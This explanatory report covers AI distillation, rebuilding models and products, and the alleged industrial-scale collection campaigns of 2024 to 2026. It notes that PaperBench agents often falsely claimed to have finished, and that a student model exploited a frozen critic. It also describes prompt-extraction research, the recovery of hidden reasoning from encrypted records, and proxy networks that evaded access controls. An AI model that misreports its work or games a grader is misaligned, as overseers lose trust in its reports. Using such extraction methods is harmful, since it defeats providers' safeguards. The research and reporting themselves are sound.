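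Automatic tests make it easy to select successful trajectories. *SWE-Prime* (2026) started from a public set of 67,074 trajectories by one of Alibaba's Qwen models and discarded all but the 32,161 that had solved their problem. During fine-tuning, the loss covers the agent's actions but not the tools' output, which the student does not need to predict.

A trajectory can pass the tests and still be a bad example to train on. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found successful runs in which the agent had read file after file in a loop. These runs made up under 4% of the data for their larger student model, but leaving them in lowered its success rate from 40.0% to 36.4%.

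That figure comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Lauffer and colleagues list several earlier agents with 32 billion parameters, all built on the same family of base models. One trained on 491 trajectories solved 20.6% of the problems, and one trained on 8,447 solved 38.0%. A third, trained on 5,016 trajectories, reportedly solved 40.2%, but it solved 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues ran the test. Differences of a few points between papers therefore mean little. By 2026, fine-tuned agents of this size had reached 54.2% to 62.4%, according to *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026).

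Computer-use agents, which work through screenshots, clicks and typing, learn in the same way. *ANCHOR* (2026) and *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026) both tested students with 7 billion parameters on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks:

| Study | Training data | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ANCHOR* | 300 synthetic trajectories | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| *ANCHOR* | 1,000 synthetic trajectories | 0.9% | 7.9% |
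| *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* | 93,000 synthetic trajectories | 26.3% | 45.0% |
| *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* | 22,500 human trajectories | 26.3% | 8–10% |

The two studies started from different models, so only rows from the same study can be compared. The last row shows that training on trajectories can make a model substantially worse, even when people produced the trajectories.

The largest gains come from *OS-Wizard* (2026), which trained students to use specialised scientific software. On the ScienceBoard benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter student improved from 6.5% to 46.6%, and a 27-billion-parameter one from 5.9% to 64.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the models that produced the training data, scored 42.6%. A student can outperform its teacher if the training data contains mainly the teacher's better work, though the way *OS-Wizard* guided the exploration may also have contributed.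 The skill carried over poorly to OSWorld's general desktop tasks, where the larger student improved only from 39.1% to 42.9%.

### Letting the teacher take over

Lauffer and colleagues tested whether cloned agents drift away from their teacher. They ran two students and the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 times each on ten problems, converted the history at every turn into a list of numbers, and measured how far apart the models' histories were. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Both students had trained on Claude's trajectories, so cloning had not eliminated the drift. The measurement doesn't show how many failures the drift causes.

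The team then adapted DAgger so that the student started each task and Claude took over at a random point in the first 30 turns and finished it. In one case the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before Claude found and fixed it. The team kept the runs that passed the tests and trained the student only on Claude's part of them.

| Further training of the 32-billion-parameter student | SWE-bench Verified |
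|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full Claude trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 full trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 full trajectories | 40.0% |
| The same kind of data, with the student's own turns included in the loss | 31.8% |

The student in the "untrained" row had already learned from 2,000 other Claude trajectories. The third row is the most informative, because its student solved 15 more of the 500 problems than the student in the second row, with about a third less data. That margin is suggestive but not large.

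### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student model generates its own attempts and the teacher model evaluates them. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) presents this as a way to address the same mismatch between fixed demonstrations and the situations a model encounters in use.

The original version needs the teacher's token probabilities. With $p_\theta$ for the student's probabilities and $q$ for the teacher's, training minimises the average, over the student's own attempts $t$, of

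$$\sum_{j}\log\frac{p_\theta(t_j\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})}{q(t_j\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})}$$

Suppose the student writes a file name that it gave a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given 0.03. This token adds $\log 20$, about 3.0, to the sum. If the teacher had also given it 0.6, it would add nothing. The student therefore learns, token by token, which of its choices the teacher would give a low probability.

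An outsider can rarely get a commercial model's scores for text that the student model wrote. *SODA* (2026) notes that access to a model such as GPT-5 or Claude gives a copier only generated text. If a provider also offers log-probabilities for the teacher's own output, these still don't directly provide scores for the student's text.

DAgger needs only text, because the teacher writes down the action it would have taken. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared the two approaches using an open-weight teacher, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which let them run both. In their version, chance decides at every turn whether student or teacher acts, and the teacher's share shrinks as training goes on. The teacher supplies its preferred action at every turn in either case. These are the success rates on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified problems:

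| Training | Needed from the teacher | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitation of successful teacher runs | Text | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Token probabilities | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Teacher takes over midway | Text | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing | Text | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger-style training beat plain imitation by 4.4 and 6.4 percentage points, so the lack of token probabilities was no handicap here. Li and colleagues argue that a weak student's early attempts often fail so soon that the teacher can only comment on runs that are already beyond recovery, and that letting the teacher sometimes act keeps the run going. The method requires a call to the teacher at every turn of every training run.

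### The teacher as grader

A teacher can also judge an attempt in words or with a score. In *EvoOPD* (2026), the teacher reads the student's attempt and returns a diagnosis and corrections. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes OVD, which uses the teacher's scores for the student's attempts as the reward in reinforcement learning. This works without token probabilities, but the copier has to pay for grades throughout training.

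Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, avoid this by training a second model, the critic, to stand in for the teacher. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts. For each prompt, the critic $D$ scores the teacher's answer $y$ and the student's own answer $\hat y$, and learns to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\left(D(y)-D(\hat y)\right),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-a)}$$

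If the critic scores the teacher's answer 3 and the student's 1, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 2.13. The student's reward is the critic's score for its answer, so the student learns to write answers that the critic can't distinguish from GPT-5-Chat's. Both models keep training together. When Ye and colleagues froze the critic instead, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

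GPT-4o scored the results on 500 new prompts, giving the teacher 51.7:

| Student | Before | Plain imitation | With the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Adding the critic raised scores by 0.5 to 1.6 points over plain imitation. On three other sets of prompts, plain imitation helped little and sometimes hurt, while the critic improved every student. In almost all comparisons, human judges also preferred the students trained with the critic more than half the time.

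Ye and colleagues call the largest student comparable to GPT-5-Chat, but this scale is weak evidence for that, because the same student scored 50.0, only 1.7 points below the teacher, before it was trained on any of the teacher's answers. The critic also rewards resemblance to the teacher, and the team credits the method with capturing GPT-5-Chat's overall style. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that style misleads judges of chatbots. The coding results are better evidence that feedback on a student's own attempts improves its work, because a program checks whether the problem is solved.

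The methods also differ in the access to the teacher they require. DAgger, takeovers and grading need a teacher that keeps answering while the student trains, so a provider can cut off the feedback by closing the account. The critic needs only stored answers, so a copier who has already collected them can finish training without sending another query.

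## Rebuilding systems from papers, demonstrations and instructions

Rebuilding a system from published descriptions saves on queries, but the savings tend to come back as training costs. How much work remains depends on what the owner published:

| What the owner published | What a rebuilder learns | What a rebuilder still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | The goal is achievable, and what success looks like | The method and the failure rate |
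| The architecture | How the parts of the model fit together | The parameter values |
| The training recipe | The stages of training and their settings | The data, the computing power and any undocumented fixes |
| The training data | What the model learned from | The recipe and the computing power |
| The evaluation | A score to aim for | A way to reach it |
| A product's instructions and tools | What the product tells its model to do | The model and the software behind each tool |

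### GPT-2 and its missing data

In 2019, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but delayed releasing the full model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling trained a replacement by adapting the code of Grover, a similar published model. They valued the cloud computing at about $50,000 and noted that slower methods would cost less.

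The students had to guess more about the data, because OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned the web pages linked on Reddit that GPT-2 had learned from. They collected pages whose links had more than three upvotes, removed Wikipedia because many tests use it, kept only English text and deleted near-duplicates. They also dropped every document shorter than 128 tokens but set no maximum length. When OpenAI later released a sample of its data, the shortest document had 40 tokens (counted differently) and the longest had 1,024.

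Their model still had a similar perplexity to GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A score of 17 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 17 equally likely tokens. Similar perplexity suggests similar skill at predicting text, but it doesn't show that the models write the same things or make the same mistakes.

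*Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes undocumented hardware problems that no paper on GPT-2 would have covered and that its developer had to solve by trial and error. *How I (almost) replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 (124M version)* (bkkaggle, 2020) reports a perplexity of 21 against OpenAI's 17 for the smallest GPT-2, after about an eighth as many training iterations. By 2024, a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a model of that size in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024). The full GPT-2 is about twelve times larger, so the $20 isn't directly comparable with the students' $50,000, but the cost of rebuilding a model falls quickly after publication.

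### AlphaFold 3 and the open copies

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules they bind to. The team behind Boltz-1 replicated the method in DeepMind's technical report, with its own changes to the architecture, data selection and training. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* claims accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's on a varied test set and on CASP15, a standard benchmark. The team released its code, parameters and data under a licence that allows commercial use. The team also had an advantage over the students who rebuilt GPT-2, because biologists deposit the structures they determine in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

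Researchers still dispute whether the copies match AlphaFold 3. Elliott, Simpkin and Rigden (2025) wrote in *ABCFold* that it was not yet clear whether the latest tools did equally well on every type of target. The sharpest disagreement is over predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, which matters for drug design. According to the review *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 47.9% of these cases in the FoldBench benchmark, well ahead of the other models. But *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* reports that Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, did notably better than AlphaFold 3 on recent structures, especially those of antibodies bound to their targets.

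The two reviews use different test sets, and the first discusses AlphaFold 3's lead alongside Boltz-1, so a newer copy could have closed the gap. But *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* still found Boltz-2 slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3. The copies are therefore probably close to the original overall, but an antibody laboratory would have to test them on its own targets.

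### Rebuilding o1 and R1

People trying to rebuild OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, had much less information. They knew its benchmark scores and that a model could solve harder problems by writing long reasoning traces, but OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1.

A group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University first tried to work out a method. It had a model explore a tree of possible solution steps, then selected paths that included wrong turns but ended in correct answers. It added text explaining each mistake and trained a student model on the whole path. Even this attempt used an OpenAI model, GPT-4, to refine some of the steps, according to the survey *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024).

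The group then took what it called a shortcut. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, fine-tuned a Qwen base model with 72 billion parameters on tens of thousands of long solutions distilled from o1's API. They had first trained it on detailed solutions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten from existing ones. The teacher, o1-mini, showed only summaries of its reasoning, so the group had it expand them. About ten weeks after o1's announcement, the student had these results:

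| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| Student | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |
| o1-mini, the teacher | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |

The student solved one more problem than o1-preview, a lead too small to mean much, and eight fewer than its teacher. But the experiment shows how tempting distillation is for a group that wants a good score quickly. Huang and colleagues warn that distillation limits a student to roughly what its teacher can do and doesn't show researchers how to build the teacher.

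Huang and colleagues also argue that many groups distilled o1 without admitting it. They scored seven replication projects out of 100 for openness, giving their own two 76 and 79 and the other five between 0 and 33. The low scores show that the other teams disclosed little, which isn't evidence of distillation. Huang and colleagues also withheld some details of their own distillation, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

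DeepSeek published far more about R1 in January 2025. Its report described the training method and gave a score that rebuilders could compare their results with. Reinforcement learning alone had brought the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model to 47% on AIME 2024. ByteDance's DAPO project trained the same base model that year. Its first run used the algorithm that DeepSeek had described and scored only 30%. After four changes to the algorithm, it reached 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run on that model. A published method can therefore leave out adjustments that matter a great deal. Anyone who only wanted R1's abilities could skip this work, because DeepSeek had released the model itself and smaller models distilled from it.

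### Copying a product with a rented model

Someone rebuilding a product based on a language model can often copy everything except the model. That includes the interface and the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its work and controls what happens next. A demonstration shows much of this. If an agent opens a terminal, edits a file and looks something up in a browser, viewers know which tools to build.

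OpenDevin, an open project later renamed OpenHands, began after Cognition AI demonstrated Devin, its software-engineering agent. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and Song, 2024) describes a platform on which agents write code, use a command line and browse the web inside an isolated environment, and reports evaluations of its agents on 15 benchmarks. The project continued after the initial excitement faded, and *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) presents a later version as a foundation for production agents.

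*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) turned one of Cognition's demonstrations into a test. The agent has to read a blog post, then set up an image generator on a cloud service to produce pictures with a hidden message. OpenHands and two other open systems had 30 minutes for each task in the collection. A test like this can show whether a copy can do what the original did in the demonstration. But a company chooses which run to show, so a copy that passed might still be much less reliable than the original, or more reliable.

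Hugging Face's copy of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports, allows a better comparison. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) describes a 24-hour rebuild that started just after OpenAI's launch. The team tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps of research:

| System | Score on GAIA's validation questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 without a scaffold | under 7% |
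| Magentic-One, an earlier open system | about 46% |
| Hugging Face's copy, actions in JSON | 33% |
| Hugging Face's copy, actions in code | 55.15% |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 67.36% |

The two versions of the copy differ only in how the model states its actions. In one, the model writes a separate request for each action in JSON, a format for structured requests. In the other, it writes a short program that can combine many actions. Four parallel searches of five steps each would take 20 requests in JSON but could fit into one program. The version that writes programs scored 22 percentage points higher, and the team had chosen this approach without any knowledge of OpenAI's scaffold. The team had also borrowed its text-only browser and file reader from Magentic-One, so the day's work started from a strong base.

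The team rented its model, too. Futurism reported that the copy worked well with OpenAI's o1. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica* quotes OpenAI as saying that the original used a version of o3 optimised for browsing and data analysis. It also claims that the copy had matched the original's performance, but the scores contradict this. TechCrunch, quoted in the forum thread *Open Deep Research* (2025), called o3 the crucial component that the copies lacked. *Agents Go Deep* adds that Hugging Face had not tried to reproduce the training. It also says that an open project called gpt-researcher had been doing web research with agents since 2023.

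The remaining 12-point gap can't all be attributed to the model, because Hugging Face thought OpenAI's browser was probably much better too. Copying the scaffold also leaves the rebuilder dependent on the rented model's owner, unless a suitable open model is available. McConnon's *Deep research on a dime* describes Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model made for this kind of work, which its developers claim is faster and cheaper than comparable agents.

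### What a product's instructions reveal

A demonstration doesn't show the system prompt, which is the text that a product gives its model before each conversation. This prompt can set the model's tone, the format of its answers, the subjects it should avoid and the order in which it should do things. It usually comes with descriptions of what each of the model's tools does and what inputs it needs.

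Suppose a travel assistant has a tool for finding hotels that accepts a city, dates and a maximum price. The tool's description shows that the assistant can filter by price, and the system prompt may include an instruction to always offer three options. A competitor could copy both features in an afternoon. But neither text contains the hotel database, the program that ranks the results or the model that interprets the traveller's request.

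Researchers have often recovered prompts from a model's replies. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) tested 11 models on three collections of prompts. For seven open-weight models, the average share of prompts recovered word for word ranged from 42.5% to 74.1%, and the share recovered approximately ranged from 67.9% to 94.5%. These rates depend heavily on the set-up. The paper reported 44.6% exact recovery from Llama-2-chat-7B, but in *DORY* (2024), the best of a range of handwritten requests recovered less than 7.3% of prompts on average from the same model.

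Both papers studied models from 2023, so their rates are poor evidence about current products. Outside an experiment, someone copying a system also has to work out whether the recovered text is the real prompt, since a model can generate a plausible but false one.

Products vary widely in how much of their behaviour comes from their prompts. A simple writing assistant may be little more than a public model with a page of instructions, and a copier with the prompt and access to the same model could reproduce it almost completely. OpenAI trained the model behind Deep Research for its task, so someone with only the instructions would lack the result of that training.

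Instructions that work for one model can also fail for another. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) changed an agent's prompts to encourage it to work in small steps and removed its ability to stop early. OpenAI's o1 improved from 13.2% to 24.4% on their tasks, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. They made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. It still suggests that someone who copies a product's instructions to a different model may have to rewrite them.

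### Can agents rebuild research from a paper?

The tasks in that experiment come from PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI made to test whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research. If agents could do this reliably, rebuilding a published system would need much less skilled labour.

PaperBench uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. An agent receives a paper and must write all the code, then supply a script that reproduces the results. It may browse the web but may not look at the researchers' code. Starace and colleagues run the script on a fresh machine so that an agent can't get credit for copying numbers from the paper into its output.

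To grade the replications, the researchers worked with the papers' authors to divide each one into small requirements, 8,316 across all the papers. The requirements form a tree, and the score for each branch is a weighted average of the scores below it. If an agent scores 50% on a branch with a weight of 3 and 100% on a branch with a weight of 1, its combined score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%. A score of 21% therefore reflects partial credit and doesn't mean that the agent replicated a fifth of the papers. A language model grades each attempt for about $66. Measured against human graders, its F1 score was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

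These were the original results with the basic scaffold:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% |
| o1 | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% |

Most of the models often stopped early or claimed to have finished. Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. The model was ahead at first because it wrote code quickly, but it barely improved after the first hour. On a simpler version of the benchmark that grades only the code, without running it, o1 scored 43.4%.

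The agents were also given clarifications from each paper's authors about details the paper had left unclear. An ordinary rebuilder lacks this help, so the scores probably overstate what the same agents could have done with the paper alone. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) studies this missing knowledge by comparing the performance of an agent's code with that of the official code. AutoReproduce, one of the agents it compares, looks for the missing details in code from related papers.

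OpenAI reported in its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2-Codex that the model had beaten all of the company's earlier models on ten of the PaperBench papers. Agents have improved most when they receive the original code. The maintainers of *CORE-Bench Hard*, which tests whether an agent can get a paper's existing code to reproduce its results, declared the benchmark solved after Claude Opus 4.5 ran in a better scaffold.

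Starting from the paper is still difficult, especially outside machine learning. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), released in October, covers 93 papers in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, and each task is to reproduce one important experiment. The ten systems it tested included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The best one fully reproduced 13 experiments (scoring above 90%), and 71 of the others were not fully reproduced by any system. Average scores ranged from 27.53% to 59.08%, so the agents usually partly reproduced the experiments. *PRBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with 30 physics papers, which agents understood much better than they could reproduce.

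These benchmarks provide little evidence about whether agents could rebuild a frontier AI model. PaperBench's agents worked with a single graphics processor, and an agent that wrote perfect training code would still need the data and computing power to run it.

### The case for publishing less

The security argument for withholding a model or its recipe is that delay limits misuse while society prepares. OpenAI made this argument about GPT-2. Gokaslan and colleagues replied that delay only worked if the model was hard to replicate. Because many others could do what the two students had done, they considered it reasonable to release their copy, which could also help people detect machine-written text. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019. OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019) also gave detection as a reason and described the staged release as a test case for developers of more powerful models.

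The barrier to rebuilding GPT-2 was low, as the students argued, but higher than their argument suggests. Most people who might have misused the model did not have $50,000 worth of computing and the patience to train their own. However, they needed only one group to rebuild it and publish a copy. Withholding a model therefore protects best when few groups can afford to rebuild it and none of them releases a copy.

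It is also hard to judge in advance whether a model is dangerous enough to withhold. Willison (2024) links to a reflection on GPT-2 by Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when GPT-2 came out. Clark warns against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because their likelihood and severity are hard to predict. He still supports the original GPT-2 paper's recommendation that governments monitor the technology more systematically.

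Secrecy harms science even when it fails to prevent copying. Gokaslan and colleagues asked OpenAI several times how it had evaluated GPT-2 and got no answer. This made their comparison less certain but didn't stop them from building the model. Publishing the exact test conditions would have helped outsiders check OpenAI's claims and given rebuilders little more than a clearer target. The same is true of publishing failure rates for a product that the public has seen only in a demonstration.

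The training recipe is a harder case, because the details that save a rebuilder months of work are also the ones other scientists need to understand why a method works. For a model with dangerous abilities, there is a reasonable argument for showing these details only to trusted reviewers. But if a company sells access to the model, keeping the recipe secret protects the method better than the abilities. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1, and Huang and colleagues responded by training on o1's outputs.

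## The collection campaigns reported from 2024 to 2026

Huang and colleagues wrote openly about training on o1's outputs. The companies that own the most capable models say others have secretly done the same on a far larger scale. Almost everything the public knows about these campaigns comes from the owners, who compete with the companies they accuse.

### Who accused whom

In early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's app became the top free iPhone app, OpenAI accused the company of distilling its models. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was one of the companies it had investigated. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* recounts that in February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all claimed that Chinese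 companies were harvesting their technology in coordinated campaigns. Google made its claim in a report on threats to its models.

Anthropic has given the most figures. In February, it counted over 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it also accused Alibaba. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described activity by seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five of them. OpenAI reported a much smaller campaign at the end of September.

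| Accuser | Accused | Period | Volume | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | – | over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading |
| | Moonshot | – | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use |
| | MiniMax | – | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Claude |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning traces, long tasks |
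| | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Reasoning traces |
| | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces |
| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, cyber skills |
| | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Coding sessions |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People linked to Moonshot, possibly others | July | 16,000 requests | Reasoning traces |

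The five totals in Anthropic's September report add up to about 190 million exchanges, but this isn't a count of training examples. Anthropic says Zhipu made over 3 million exchanges in ten days, mostly to clean up outputs it had already collected. In February, Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude partly to grade answers and partly to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive queries. Exchanges can also range from one word to a long program, so the company with the most exchanges didn't necessarily get the most useful data.

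OpenAI's figures are for extraction attempts, which the company called "not necessarily successful". It gave no success rate. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the activity began at a low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when over 4,000 users sent the 16,000 requests. OpenAI had stopped it by 28 July. The company placed people associated with Moonshot at the core of the campaign but wasn't sure that all the operators were a single actor. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports more than 15,000 users, a figure that seems to cover related activity as well as the extraction requests.

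The latest accusation has the least evidence behind it. In October, The Information cited unnamed people with direct knowledge who said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in developing DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. None of the three companies had confirmed this when IBTimes UK relayed the story.

### How the data reached the laboratories

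Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. It says the laboratories got around this through proxy services, known as "transfer stations", that resell access. These services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and some use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

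A laboratory can also buy records of past conversations. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on transcripts from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that had logged their users' exchanges with Claude. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running its own proxy service through a shell company to collect such exchanges. As evidence, it says the service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. That is suggestive, but a company could also do this to profit from reselling popular models.

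In some cases, the prompts came from the accused companies' own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded some requests for its Kimi models to Claude and showed customers Claude's answers. It relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to some customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. Xiaomi's customers apparently got answers from Xiaomi's own model, but the company then replayed their saved sessions to Claude.

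If these accounts are accurate, the companies exposed their customers' secrets to an American competitor. Anthropic describes one user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who uploaded surveillance-camera data about a single person and believed Kimi was analysing it. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers about the relay.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar ways that copiers extracted hidden reasoning. Instead of showing the reasoning, a provider gives the customer an encrypted record of it or a reference to it, so that the model can continue from it later. The copiers saved this and got a model in a different conversation to turn it back into text. Independent researchers used a related method successfully against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, according to Tom's Hardware. Their tests make the accusations more believable but don't show who else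 used the method.

### Requests per account

Dividing exchanges by accounts gives some idea of how visible a campaign was. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges over 3,500 accounts would be about 43,000 each, but this figure is probably too high. Anthropic gives "more than 3,500" as the number of accounts in use at the peak, and one of Alibaba's two main pools alone had nearly 5,000. Daily rates are safer to compare:

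| Activity | Volume | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
| Alibaba, June figures | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI's July peak | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

Most of the account counts are minimums, so the true rates per account may be lower. Even 860 requests a day could come from a legitimate customer, since a coding agent that needs 40 requests per task would send that many in about 21 tasks. Nobody would notice an account that sends six requests a day. A provider can only find a campaign of such accounts by connecting them, for instance through shared payment methods or nearly identical prompts.

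The low rates also have an innocent explanation. Proxy services carry traffic for many customers, so an account may have sent requests for several companies and for ordinary users. Anthropic says that some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A count of accounts therefore doesn't show how many served only the accused company.

### Two totals for Alibaba

Anthropic's figures for Alibaba rose from 28.8 million exchanges in June to 151 million in September. The periods they cover overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

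Both totals can be right only if the campaign grew a great deal. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if all 28.8 million fell in May and early June, Alibaba would have made another 122 million between 6 June and 31 July, or 2.2 million a day for eight weeks, during which Anthropic publicly accused it. This is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but traffic would have had to stay near that peak for most of the summer.

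It seems at least as likely that Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. The September report doesn't mention the June figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase was new activity. The number of accounts may also have dropped from over 25,000 to a few thousand because they were counted differently. The June figure covers every account used over 45 days, including any that Anthropic banned and the operators replaced, while the 3,500 were in use at the peak.

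### The US agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA, made the broadest accusation so far. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also listed the American models that several of the companies had used.

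The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek distilled doesn't fit the dates. They say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which it released in December 2024 and January 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Both came out after the period the agencies give, and too late to have been used to train V3 or R1. Claude 3.7 was also too late, since it came out a month after R1.

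Later versions could explain part of this. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept using the V3 name, releasing V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. If the agencies meant the whole V3 family, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to V3.2. But the period the agencies gave would still end too early, and later V3 models aren't evidence of how DeepSeek trained the original R1.

They don't support the agencies' argument about cost either. The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3. Of the twelve models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" were available when the report was published. DeepSeek may well have used their outputs, but most of the list is irrelevant to the original V3's cost.

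The list for Moonshot has similar problems. It includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which Moonshot could have used without breaching any restriction on access. The agencies also claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report of the same month mentions only one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. In that case, Zhipu tried to distill Fable, then gave up and switched to models with weaker safeguards. The agencies may have had other information about Moonshot, but Anthropic's account doesn't support their claim.

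The agencies' most important claim is that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' model development rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Limited computing capacity is a plausible motive. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. It also cites the Brookings Institution's suggestion that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories get close to American models with much less computing capacity.

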